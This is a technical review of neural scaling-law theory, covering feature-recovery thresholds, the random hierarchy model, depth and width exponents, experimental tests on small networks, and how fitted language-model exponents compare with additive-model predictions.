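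The spectrum also affects the plateau on which every student neuron overlaps about equally with every teacher neuron. The escape time is inversely proportional to the average squared variance. For a teacher with many neurons M and inputs with many distinct variances J, the escape time is proportional to M²/(ηJ). Because the total variance is fixed, a longer power-law list of variances makes the strongest directions stand out more from the average, and the neurons separate sooner. With 100 distinct variances, the formula gives an escape about 40 times faster than with equal variances if α = 2, and about 12 times faster if α = 1.25. In simulations, the plateau shortened as J grew and eventually disappeared. But the error function has an information exponent of 1, so this result does not cover the much longer plateaus that Ren and colleagues analysed.

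### A target built in two stages

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, kept the unstructured Gaussian inputs and made the target deeper. It has three steps:

1. Compute intermediate quantities h_1, h_2 and so on, each a random polynomial of degree q in the d inputs.
2. Square them, subtract their average, and add them up with weights of size k^(−s) and random signs.
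3. Apply a one-dimensional function g to the sum.

A feature is now a polynomial instead of a direction. For q = 2, each h_k combines products of two inputs, and squaring it gives terms of degree four. A kernel method that treats all input directions alike needs more than d^(2q) examples, because it has to learn the target as a general polynomial of degree 2q.

The paper's algorithm learns one layer at a time. It first computes all products of q inputs, roughly d^q of them, and uses them to build a label-weighted matrix whose leading eigenvectors approximate the polynomials h_k. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues built a similar matrix from the raw inputs. Once the h_k are known, learning the second layer is a much smaller problem of the same kind, and fitting g is a one-dimensional regression.

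The thresholds are the same as for a single hidden layer, with d^q in place of d. The algorithm finds feature k once n reaches about d^q·k^(2s), and for s above 1/2 the error falls as

(n/d^q)^(−(2s−1)/(2s))

Composition therefore changes how many examples it takes to start learning, but not the slope. For d = 100, q = 2 and s = 1, ignoring constants, the first feature takes 10,000 examples, the tenth takes a million, and the kernel method needs 100 million.

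The algorithm extends one from *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026), which left control of the estimated eigenvectors as a conjecture. Proving this is difficult because neighbouring feature strengths are close together. A standard bound requires the noise to be smaller than the gap between them. That gap shrinks as k^(−s−1), so the bound would guarantee recovery only after d^q·k^(2s+2) examples. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved the sharper threshold, and also that their algorithm fails below it. Without the second result, weak features might appear before the threshold, and the slope would be uncertain.

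For s above 1/2, the error law is proved only for linear g and conjectured for nonlinear g. Most of the experiments use s = 0.4, where the theory predicts no such power law, so they test the order and timing of the features more than the exponent. The algorithm also needs the target's structure in advance, which a network trained by SGD would have to learn.

### Two wide hidden layers

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier also analysed a teacher with two hidden layers, both with widths proportional to d. Even the ideal student learns nothing until n is of the order of d². At that point it learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second in a single jump. The error then falls as

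k_1·d/n

where k_1 is the width of the first layer. The data exponent is 1 for every choice of feature strengths, so s has disappeared from the slope.

Counting parameters makes this plausible. The first layer has k_1·d weights, and every second-layer feature depends on all of them. The number of learnable second-layer features grows gradually, as (n/k_1)^(1/(2s)), which is the one-hidden-layer law with d replaced by k_1. But by the time n reaches d², the student can learn so many of these features that the missing ones add little to the error, and most of it comes from imprecision in the shared first layer. With s = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the data here, compared with a hundred times for a network with one hidden layer that still has features to discover.

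The compositional target doesn't have this bottleneck, because each of its weak features has its own polynomial, which the algorithm can find separately. Nguyen and Barbier's calculation is heuristic, but it agrees with their simulations of the ideal student.

### The random hierarchy model

Gaussian inputs lack the nested structure of language, in which sentences consist of phrases and phrases consist of words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study data with this structure. The model is a small artificial grammar with ℓ levels and v symbols at each level. Each symbol has r groups of b symbols from the level below, chosen at random and then fixed. These groups are synonyms because any of them can stand for the symbol, and no two symbols share a group.

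To generate an example, one chooses a class label, replaces it with one of its r groups, replaces each symbol in that group with one of that symbol's groups, and continues down to the lowest level. The result is a string of d = b^ℓ tokens, and the task is to name the class. With b = 2, ℓ = 3, r = 8 and eight classes, there are about 16.8 million possible strings of eight tokens.

Deep convolutional networks learned such tasks from about

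n* = (number of classes) × r^ℓ

examples, which is 4,096 in this case. Since r^ℓ equals d^(ln r/ln b), the number grows only as a power of the string length. Deep fully connected networks behaved similarly. Two-layer networks succeeded only after training on a substantial fraction of all possible strings, and the number of strings grows exponentially with d. (The two-layer experiments used strings of four tokens and varied the number of symbols, so the exponential growth with length is an extrapolation.)

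Deep networks need so few examples because synonymous groups occur equally often with each class, since swapping one for another never changes the class. A network that can measure these frequencies can therefore merge synonyms without being given the grammar. Groups that stand for different symbols differ in these frequencies by a relative amount of about √(vr/r^ℓ). The sampling error with n examples is about √(vr × number of classes/n), which equals this difference at n*.

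Once a layer has merged the synonyms, the string is effectively b times shorter and has one fewer level. The remaining problem needs fewer examples than the first one, so the same data are enough for every level. A two-layer network cannot repeat this step because it has no further layers.

Depth alone is not enough, because deep networks trained in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the grammar. Feature-learning networks needed exponentially many too when the researchers chose rules that removed the correlations between groups and classes.

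With equally likely rules, the classification error drops at a single sample size and there is no power law. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made the rules at one level unequal, giving the k-th most common rule a probability proportional to k^(−2s) (they write 2s as 1 + a). The classification error then falls with exponent (2s−1)/(2s), as in the parity tasks, but only once n is well above v·r^(ℓ−1). With 25 symbols and 25 synonyms, this threshold is 625 examples for two levels and about 390,000 for four. Experiments with convolutional networks on two-level tasks agreed with both the predicted exponent and the sample size at which the power law begins.

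Next-token prediction works differently. To predict the last token better, the network has to use more distant context, whose correlation with that token is weaker. Each further level takes r² times as many examples and divides the reducible loss by v^(b−1)/r, so

q_n = ln(v^(b−1)/r)/(2 ln r)

The rule probabilities affect the loss floor and the details of the curve, but s does not appear in the exponent. With 32 symbols, eight synonyms and groups of two, 64 times the data cuts the reducible loss to a quarter, which gives q_n = 1/3. Deep transformers showed this slope both when all rules were equally likely and when one rule per symbol had all the probability. For this grammar, the formula equals h/(2c), which Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues later tested on real text.

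### When a two-layer exponent can stand in for a deep one

| Task | Data exponent | Examples needed before the error starts to fall this way |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, noisy labels | (2s−1)/(2s) | about d |
| Compositional target of degree 2q | (2s−1)/(2s) | about d^q |
| Two hidden layers with widths proportional to d | 1 | about d² |
| Random hierarchy, classification | (2s−1)/(2s) | about v·r^(ℓ−1) |
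| Random hierarchy, next token | ln(v^(b−1)/r)/(2 ln r) | about v·r, for equally likely rules |

The two-layer exponent carries over when each weak feature adds separately to what the network has already learned, as with the compositional target and rare rules in classification. The exponent does not carry over when all features depend on a shared lower layer, or when the network improves by learning deeper levels of a hierarchy. In all of these cases, the number of examples needed to begin learning differs from the two-layer result.

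Language models are trained on next-token prediction, which is the least favourable case in the table. Word frequencies follow a power law, but in the random hierarchy model this leaves the exponent unchanged. A value of s fitted to a language model's loss curve could therefore describe the curve well without measuring the strength of any feature. These deeper models are also special cases; in the random hierarchy model, for example, every sentence has the same tree.

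### Depth as a resource of its own

In two-layer theories, a model can grow only by becoming wider. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derived separate exponents for width and depth in a simplified transformer. Each prompt contains p input-output pairs from a new linear rule, and the network must predict the output for another input without changing its weights. The network uses linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. After training, each layer in effect performs one step of gradient descent on the regression problem in the prompt.

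Whether depth helps depends on the training prompts. If the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt, the network can store the inverse of that covariance in its weights. One layer then solves the problem for very long prompts, but the solution fails if the covariance changes. If the covariance is instead rotated at random for each prompt, the network has no single inverse to store. It has to learn a general method, and more layers help even when prompts are infinitely long.

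For the rotated case, let the input variances fall as k^(−α) and the target's power beyond direction k as k^(−αβ). With H layers, width m and training time t, and leaving out constants, the loss is

L ≈ t^(−β/(2+β)) + m^(−αβ) + H^(−β) + p^(−αβ)

The depth term has the same form as the fixed-feature law. H steps of gradient descent resolve the directions with λ_k above about 1/H and leave an error of H^(−β), just as t training steps leave an error of t^(−β) in a kernel method.

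The loss falls more slowly with training time than with depth because the network has to learn how large a step to take. If the total step size over all layers is g, the loss is about g^(−β) and its slope is about g^(−β−1). Gradient flow then gives g ∝ t^(1/(2+β)), so the loss falls as t^(−β/(2+β)), which is the first term. The time exponent depends on how the weights are parameterised. When Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan trained the attention matrices separately instead of as one combined matrix, it rose from β/(2+β) to 5β/(5β+2). For β = 0.5, that is an increase from 0.20 to 0.56, while the depth exponent stays at 0.5.

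Increasing only the width or only the depth of the network eventually stops helping. The best shape balances the width term m^(−αβ) against the depth term H^(−β), so the number of layers H should grow in proportion to m^α. For α = 1.5, doubling the width requires about 2.8 times as many layers, whereas a common practice is to increase both in proportion. The loss in this model therefore depends on the network's shape as well as its parameter count. Transformers with ordinary softmax attention, trained with Adam on the same kind of task, also improved with depth.

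## Which predictions can be tested, and how have they fared on small networks?

Experimenters can test much of the two-layer theory on networks small enough to train many times. So far, the formula for the time exponent has held up best and the claim about the order of architectures has held up worst. The table lists six claims and what would count against each. Bordelon and colleagues proposed the three about hard tasks, architectures and SGD noise, which they suspect hold more widely than their exact formulas. The other three come from additive models.

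| Claim | What to measure | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learning raises the time exponent only on hard tasks (β below 1) | β from the initial kernel, then q_t with fixed and with learned features | No gain on a hard task, or a gain on an easy one |
| Architectures rank in the same order with fixed and with learned features | q_t for several architectures on one task, in both regimes | Two architectures that swap places |
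| SGD noise does not alter the exponents on hard tasks | q_t at several batch sizes | A late slope that depends on batch size |
| Features appear strongest first | The time or width at which the network learns each feature | Weak features that regularly appear before strong ones |
| Exponents move when the data's power law changes | Exponents on versions of a task that differ only in s or β | Exponents that stay the same |
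| One number, s, sets the width, time and data exponents | q_m, q_t and q_n on the same task | Values that break the relations below |

### Removing the unknown s

In the additive model of Ren and colleagues, the width exponent is q_m = 2s − 1, so s = (1 + q_m)/2. Putting this into the formulas for time and data gives

q_t = (2s − 1)/s = 2q_m/(1 + q_m) at a fixed step size

q_n = (2s − 1)/(2s) = q_m/(1 + q_m) with the step size tuned to the number of samples

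The predictions no longer depend on the unknown s. If the loss falls with width with an exponent of 0.3, it should fall with training time with an exponent of 0.46 and with data with an exponent of 0.23. The data exponent must be smaller than the width exponent and below 1.

Any time exponent q_t between 0 and 2 corresponds to an allowed strength exponent, s = 1/(2 − q_t), so fitting s to a single curve will almost always succeed. Measuring the width exponent q_m as well tests the model, because both exponents must give the same s. The model would be wrong for a network with q_m = 0.6 and q_t = 0.3, for example, since the width exponent requires s = 0.8 and the time exponent requires s = 0.59. Also measuring q_C would not test the model further, because q_C = q_m·q_t/(q_m + q_t) holds for any theory in which width and time limit the loss separately.

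The exponents q_m and q_t together also help to tell additive models apart, because their ratio q_m/q_t equals τ, the power with which learning time grows from one feature to the next. If q_m = 0.6, a time exponent q_t of 0.75 suggests that the features differ in strength, while 0.375 suggests that they differ in how often they occur, as in the parity tasks.

In practice, it is difficult to measure the exponents precisely enough to test the predictions. Near q_m = 0.3, an error of 0.05 in the width exponent shifts the predicted time exponent by about 0.06. The same problem affects a different relation in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025), which multiplies two measured exponents to predict the data exponent of image classifiers. The predictions range from 0.60 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits to 0.14 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.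 The uncertainties were similar throughout, so the relative error was largest for the small exponents.

In Nguyen and Barbier's *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Adam-trained students with s = 1 roughly followed a width exponent of 1 and a data exponent of 1/2, as the data relation requires. This checks the relation at only one value of s. Students as wide as the teacher also had a steeper data slope, so a test that ignores width could wrongly reject the relation.

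Bordelon and colleagues' theory has two unknowns, α and β, so measured exponents for size and time cannot contradict each other in the same way. The theory can still be tested because both values come from the initial kernel, before training starts.

### Functions on a circle

For their first test, Bordelon and colleagues chose tasks where they could set α and β themselves. Each input is a point on a circle, given by its angle θ. Because of the symmetry, the modes of the initial kernel are waves, cos kθ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target is a sum of these waves with weights k^(−r). The activation function is ReLU raised to a power p, which makes the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(−2p). Hence

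α = 2p and β = (2r − 1)/(2p)

With ordinary ReLU and r = 1, β is 0.5, and feature learning should raise the time exponent from 0.50 to 0.67. Squaring the ReLU makes the same target harder, with β falling to 0.25, and feature learning should then raise the exponent from 0.25 to 0.40. With ordinary ReLU and r = 2, β is 1.5, so the task is easy and the exponent should be 1.5 with or without feature learning.

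The networks had four layers and a width of 512, and were trained with online SGD. Their loss curves closely followed the predicted slopes across different targets and activation functions. On easy tasks, feature learning did not change the slope late in training.

This is a better result than one might expect, since the formula comes from a two-layer linear model and these networks are deeper and nonlinear. What it confirms is the step from a power law in the task to a power law in the loss. It can't show that photographs or sentences contain such a power law, because here the experimenters put it in by hand, along with the features themselves. The simulations of Ren and colleagues and of Nguyen and Barbier have the same limitation. A theory could pass every test of this kind and still be wrong about real data. (Failure would be more informative, since the task already satisfies the theory's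 main assumption.)

### Handwritten digits and small photographs

Experimenters can't choose the exponents for image data, so Bordelon and colleagues measured them. They computed the initial kernel on the images, measured how its eigenvalues and the target's power decay, and used these measurements to predict the slope of the loss curve.

Measuring the time exponent cleanly requires a long training run that never repeats an example, and the usual image datasets are too small. The researchers therefore used a diffusion model to generate MNIST-1M, a large set of artificial handwritten digits. For photographs, they used CIFAR-5M, an existing set of several million generated images. Earlier work had found that networks learn from CIFAR-5M much as they do from the original CIFAR-10 photographs, as long as no image repeats.

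On MNIST-1M, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers had β = 0.3. The formula gives a time exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.3, and the training curves agreed well with 0.46. The two exponents are easy to tell apart because, over a thousandfold increase in training time, the loss falls about 24-fold with 0.46 and only 8-fold with 0.3.

The prediction partly failed on CIFAR-5M. For a residual convolutional network, the formula predicts that feature learning raises the exponent from 0.075 to 0.14. The loss followed this prediction at first but later fell faster, especially when the feature-learning setting was high. A bad measurement of the kernel probably doesn't explain the difference. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) repeated the measurement for the same architecture, on the task of telling animate from inanimate objects. Its values correspond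 to α ≈ 1.8 and β ≈ 0.08, which would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.15.

So feature learning did help on hard tasks, but not by the amount the formula predicted. The discrepancy may be partly due to alignment, as well as to features outside the span of the initial ones. Bordelon and colleagues saw the kernel's modes turn towards the task during training, an effect that their approximation for the late exponent leaves out.

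### Does depth explain the faster improvement?

The CIFAR network also had many more than two layers. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that depth can raise the time exponent. For a linear network with L layers under gradient flow, the exponent on a hard task is

q_t = Lβ/(1 + (L − 1)β)

On an easy task, the exponent is β at any depth. Setting L = 2 in the formula gives 2β/(1 + β), the exponent that Bordelon and colleagues had derived heuristically, so the proof also confirms their result for linear networks.

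The extra gain arises because the layers multiply together, so growth in each layer's weights speeds up learning in all the others. The weights keep growing as the network learns a hard target. If we measure time by the total speed-up so far, the loss falls with exponent β at every depth. Deeper networks move along this common curve faster in ordinary training time. An earlier analysis by Bordelon and Pehlevan predicted no gain from depth because it applied the two-layer rule for kernel growth to deeper networks.

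For β = 0.075, four layers would give an exponent of 0.24 instead of 0.14, which is a change in the right direction for CIFAR-5M. But the same formula would worsen predictions that already match well. It would give 0.80 instead of 0.67 for the four-layer networks on the circle at β = 0.5, and 0.63 instead of 0.46 for the four-layer digit classifier. Depth therefore doesn't account for all three results, at least in this simple form.

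The runs may have ended before the deeper law appeared. Watanabe and colleagues show that it appears late in networks of realistic size, because each layer has to grow well beyond its initial scale. With α = 1.5, β = 0.5 and 8,192 input dimensions, and ignoring constants, each layer grows about fivefold in a two-layer network but only about twofold in a four-layer one. In their simulations, the fitted exponents approached the formula's predictions as the input dimension increased, but more slowly in deeper networks.

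The paper's own tests go only part of the way towards practical networks. On a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, with β of about 0.48, deep linear networks had steeper learning curves as depth increased. (β is much higher here than for the residual network because it depends on the kernel and the target as well as the images.) For ReLU networks on artificial tasks, the deeper ones reached a lower loss late in training at β = 0.6. At β = 1.4 the curves crossed and depth gave no consistent advantage. These results support the distinction between hard and easy tasks, though the ReLU comparison was qualitative.

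### Gains that the two-layer model rules out

In Bordelon and colleagues' model, feature learning does not improve the exponent for repeated training on a fixed data set, but at least one experiment found an improvement. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the error of a feature-learning network fell as a power of the training set size, with an exponent of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the network's initial kernel. Halving the error therefore took about four times as much data, compared with ten times for the kernel.

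A further experiment used the trained network's kernel in an ordinary kernel method with different training data. This did about as well as the network itself, and slightly better on the largest training set. The improvement therefore came from the learned features, so a theory of the data exponent has to allow feature learning to change the exponent.

*Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports that the data exponent also depends on depth. It was smaller for fully connected networks with one or two layers than for those with three to five, and adding layers within that range increased it little. A data exponent measured on a two-layer network may therefore underestimate the exponent of a deeper network on the same task.

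### Does the order of architectures survive?

The predicted exponent with learned features always increases with β. If architecture A has a larger β than architecture B on some task, A should have the larger exponent whether features are fixed or learned. If this holds, engineers could compare architectures by their initial kernels and skip much of the training. Bordelon and colleagues wrote that the prediction "deserves a greater degree of stress testing".

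The depth formula implies that the claim can hold in general only for architectures of equal depth. Linear networks of every depth have the same exponent when their features are fixed, but different ones when they learn features. Feature learning could even reverse the ranking of two architectures. For example, a two-layer network with β = 0.5 would have a time exponent of 0.67, while a five-layer network with β = 0.4 would have 0.77.

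Most of the experimental evidence comes from architecture search, where engineers score untrained networks with statistics of the neural tangent kernel. *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformer* (2024) sampled 100 pure vision transformers and 100 hybrids with convolutional layers, and compared four such scores with the networks' performance after training. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The best values were 0.07 for the pure transformers and 0.14 for the hybrids.

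*Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (2022) found that on two older benchmarks where kernel scores had looked better, simply counting parameters ranked the networks about as well as the scores did. The scores also correlated strongly with the parameter count, so their success may be weak evidence about the kernel.

These results are discouraging but indirect, because they use a summary statistic of the kernel rather than the exponent of a network trained with fixed features. A proper test would train each architecture with fixed features and again with learned features, and compare the two rankings of exponents.

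The theory does better at ranking tasks for a given network. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, 2021) found that fixed-feature approximations ranked certain tasks correctly by difficulty, even when the real networks performed very differently. They also found tasks on which the real network did worse than its approximation, mostly because the changing kernel led it to overfit. Theories of online training cannot predict this overfitting because they assume each example is used only once.

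### Noise from small batches

Bordelon and colleagues predict that on hard tasks (β below 1), the noise from small batches fades faster than the loss. In simulations of their model, smaller batches added some error on these tasks without changing the slope of the loss curve, though they did change it on super-easy tasks. The prediction is consistent with earlier experiments, which found that SGD noise matters little when networks train online on real data. The theory therefore explains a result that was already known.

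A sharper test would compare Bordelon and colleagues' model with that of Ren and colleagues. In Ren and colleagues' model, runs with the step size tuned to their length have half the exponent of a single run with a constant step size. In Bordelon and colleagues' model, longer runs on hard tasks don't need smaller steps, so the two exponents should be equal. An experimenter could tune the step size for several run lengths, fit an exponent to the final losses, and compare it with the exponent of a single long run.

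### The order of learning and the data's power law

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, tested how long networks take to learn individual features. They trained three-layer ReLU networks online on polynomials of CIFAR-5M images, one polynomial per network, and recorded how long each took to reach an error of 0.1. They had already estimated each polynomial's eigenvalue λ under the initial kernel from the covariance of the images. The training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2), whereas for a network with fixed features it would be proportional to λ^(−1).

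Kernel growth of the kind that Bordelon and colleagues describe gives the same square root. While the polynomial is still unlearned, the loss stays near its starting value and the kernel grows in proportion to training time t. The mode's cumulative training then grows as λt², so the time needed to learn it is proportional to λ^(−1/2). But each network had only one polynomial to learn, so the experiment does not show that features are learned in this order when they compete within one task.

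*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) studied competing tasks by varying network width instead of training time. The k-th task appeared with a frequency proportional to k raised to a power between −0.5 and −2, and widths ranged from 8 to 128. More frequent tasks needed less width, as predicted. When the frequencies fell steeply, the networks used extra width to learn more directions of the common tasks before learning rare ones. Counting one feature per task would therefore give the wrong width exponent in such cases.

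The evidence that exponents follow the data's power law is mixed. Exponents did follow it on the circle, where changing the target changed the slope, but changing the activation function also changed the slope. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture, and lists this as an open puzzle. In the random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues, the exponent depends on the rule frequencies in classification but not in next-token prediction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws in transformers that learned to predict random walks on graphs, even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure.

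## Do the exponents measured in language models agree with the theory?

The measured exponents agree with the theory loosely at best. If the additive model's strength exponent s is estimated from how language-model loss falls with size, the measured data exponent lies between the model's two predictions. The measurements are also too uncertain for a strict test, since two fits to the same training runs give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. A theory based on the statistics of text has done better on small language models, but its creators do not expect it to hold for shallow networks.

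### The measured values

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for training tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and reported exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, respectively. Researchers usually call these the Chinchilla runs, after a model that DeepMind used the results to design.

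Much of the gap between the two pairs comes from the floor E. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponents describe how fast the whole loss falls, whereas Hoffmann's describe only the reducible part. Suppose the loss is 2.4, of which 0.6 is reducible and falls with an exponent of 0.35. The whole loss then falls with an exponent of 0.35 × 0.6/2.4, or about 0.09, which is close to Kaplan's values.

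*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published plots and refitted the same formula, obtaining exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for tokens. Hoffmann's published values fitted the reconstructed data badly because the original optimiser had stopped too early. Hoffmann's confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* repeated the fit on 245 of the runs and found nearly the same exponents, with a loss floor of 1.82.

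The correction changes the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Optimal model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)), which is C^0.45 with Hoffmann's exponents and C^0.51 with the corrected ones. Hoffmann's two other methods had already suggested that model size and data should grow at equal rates, which means C^0.5.

The newest large set of fits comes from Meta. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, applied Hoffmann's formula to two grids of training runs. On Farseer, a public grid from 2025 with 404 runs of up to 6.4 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.27 and 0.24. On their own grid of 134 runs, they were 0.34 and 0.31. The formula worked well in the middle of each grid but was wrong by several per cent for small models trained on a lot of data and large models trained on little. Adding one exponent, k, removed most of this error:

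L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. For other values of k, the benefit of extra data depends on model size. If data are plentiful, the reducible loss falls with model size as N^(−ak), so ak and bk are the values to compare with other exponents. Both are much smaller than the exponents from Hoffmann's formula.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Floor |
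|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.095 | none |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| The same runs, k = 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k = 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| The same runs, k = 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

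(Floors depend on the text and on how the tokeniser splits it, so they are comparable only within one set of runs.)

### Why the exponents are so uncertain

No training run gets close to the loss floor, so researchers have to estimate the floor together with the exponent. If the true floor is 1.8 and the exponent is 0.35, the loss might fall from 2.40 to 2.07 and then to 1.92 over two tenfold increases in model size. A researcher who assumed a floor of 1.7 would find an average exponent of 0.25 from the same losses. The points would curve slightly on a log-log plot, but a little noise would hide the curve.

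The same trade-off explains why the floor in the table is near zero, even though Videau and colleagues do not believe that text has almost no irreducible uncertainty. A smaller k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scales, which bends the curve much as a higher floor would, and none of their runs is large enough to separate the two effects.

The exponents also depend on the choice of formula. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, which on the Chinchilla data replaces the single data exponent with two, 1.295 and 0.182. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits a separate curve in D for each model size and finds data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. If Hoffmann's formula were exactly right, all of these exponents would be the same apart from noise.

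Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this freedom matters for forecasts. They fitted four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3, using the usual procedure. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. Better optimisation does not solve the problem, however, because on artificial data two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

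Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that power laws with similar exponents look almost identical over a narrow range of scales, so small errors in the measured losses become large errors in the exponents. If every run also has the same number of tokens per parameter, the terms A/N^a and B/D^b rise and fall together, and a fit cannot separate their effects. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted A for models trained on Wikipedia was about 4.3 million when model size and data increased together, and 239 when they varied separately.

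Training settings can also change the measured exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found that optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.5 and suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed the discrepancy by counting the last layer's compute, adjusting the warm-up period and tuning the optimiser separately at each scale. Careful learning-rate decay was not essential. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap to Kaplan's use of small models and omission of embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Parameter counting matters less for Hoffmann's Chinchilla runs, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*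 (2025) tried three ways of counting their parameters and the fitted values hardly changed.

### A worked check of the additive model

Ren and colleagues do not compare their exponents with those of language models, so the comparison below is this report's own calculation. Treating Hoffmann's parameter exponent as a width exponent, q_m = 0.34, gives s = (1 + 0.34)/2 = 0.67. The additive model's relations then predict the other exponents.

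| | Step size tuned to run length | Fixed step size | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent | 0.34/1.34 = 0.25 | 0.68/1.34 = 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Optimal size grows as | C^0.43 | C^0.60 | about C^0.5 |

The tuned prediction is more relevant because each point in Hoffmann's fit is the final loss of a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. The theory of noisy labels, which next-token prediction has, gives the same data exponent. Hoffmann's original data exponent of 0.28 roughly matches this prediction, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues does not. Their data exponent of 0.37 is well above the tuned prediction, which rises only to 0.26 when q_m is 0.35. It is also larger than their parameter exponent, whereas the tuned law always gives a data exponent smaller than the width exponent.

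Optimal model size is a weak test of the theory. In the additive model, it grows as C^(1/(2 + q_m)) with a tuned step size and as C^(2/(3 + q_m)) with a fixed one. For any q_m between 0 and 1, the first power is below 0.5 and the second is above it, so a measured power near 0.5 lies between the two laws whatever the value of s.

The measured exponents vary somewhat around 0.5. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds 0.48 for the Chinchilla runs, and Zhao and Ren cite 0.52 to 0.58 from DeepSeek. The coupled fits of Videau and colleagues imply about 0.55 for the Farseer runs and 0.46 for their own. All of these lie between 0.43 and 0.60, as would the exponent of a law part-way between those for a fixed and a tuned step size. Language-model training usually lowers the step size gradually, a case that Ren and colleagues leave open.

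The coupling between size and data mildly supports the additive model. In the model's idealised form, the student has learned all features up to a limit set by its width or its training time, whichever is lower, so raising only the higher limit does not help. The loss is then the larger of the two terms instead of their sum, and the coupled formula approaches this case as k goes to zero. The fitted values of k, between 0.31 and 0.45, lie between this case and a plain sum. Videau and colleagues also estimated the slopes of the loss without assuming a formula, and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. But k was much closer to a plain sum on the original Chinchilla runs and on code, at between 0.77 and 0.90, and many other mechanisms could make a large model benefit more from extra data.

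### Width is not parameter count

The check treats width and parameter count as interchangeable, which is right for a two-layer network but not for a transformer. A transformer has about 12 × width² × depth parameters. If its width and depth grow in proportion, the width grows only as N^(1/3), and the total number of hidden neurons in all layers grows as N^(2/3). Any of these quantities could play the part of m, and the predictions change with the choice:

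| What counts as m | Its exponent, if q_N = 0.34 | Implied s | Data exponent, tuned step | Data exponent, fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| All hidden neurons | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Width of one layer | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

With hidden neurons as m, the tuned prediction of 0.34 falls within the measured range. This match is weak evidence for the theory because no one chose this row before seeing the data. Three candidates for m and two laws for the step size give six predictions spread between 0.25 and 1.01, so one of them was likely to fall near the measurement.

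Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted width and depth separately and found exponents of 0.87 for width, 0.97 for depth and 0.34 for data. They attribute such values to the design of the network and the loss function, not to power laws in the data. In the additive model, a width exponent of 0.87 would require a data exponent of 0.47 or 0.93, both higher than the measured 0.34. The two-layer theory also has nothing that corresponds to the separate benefit of depth.

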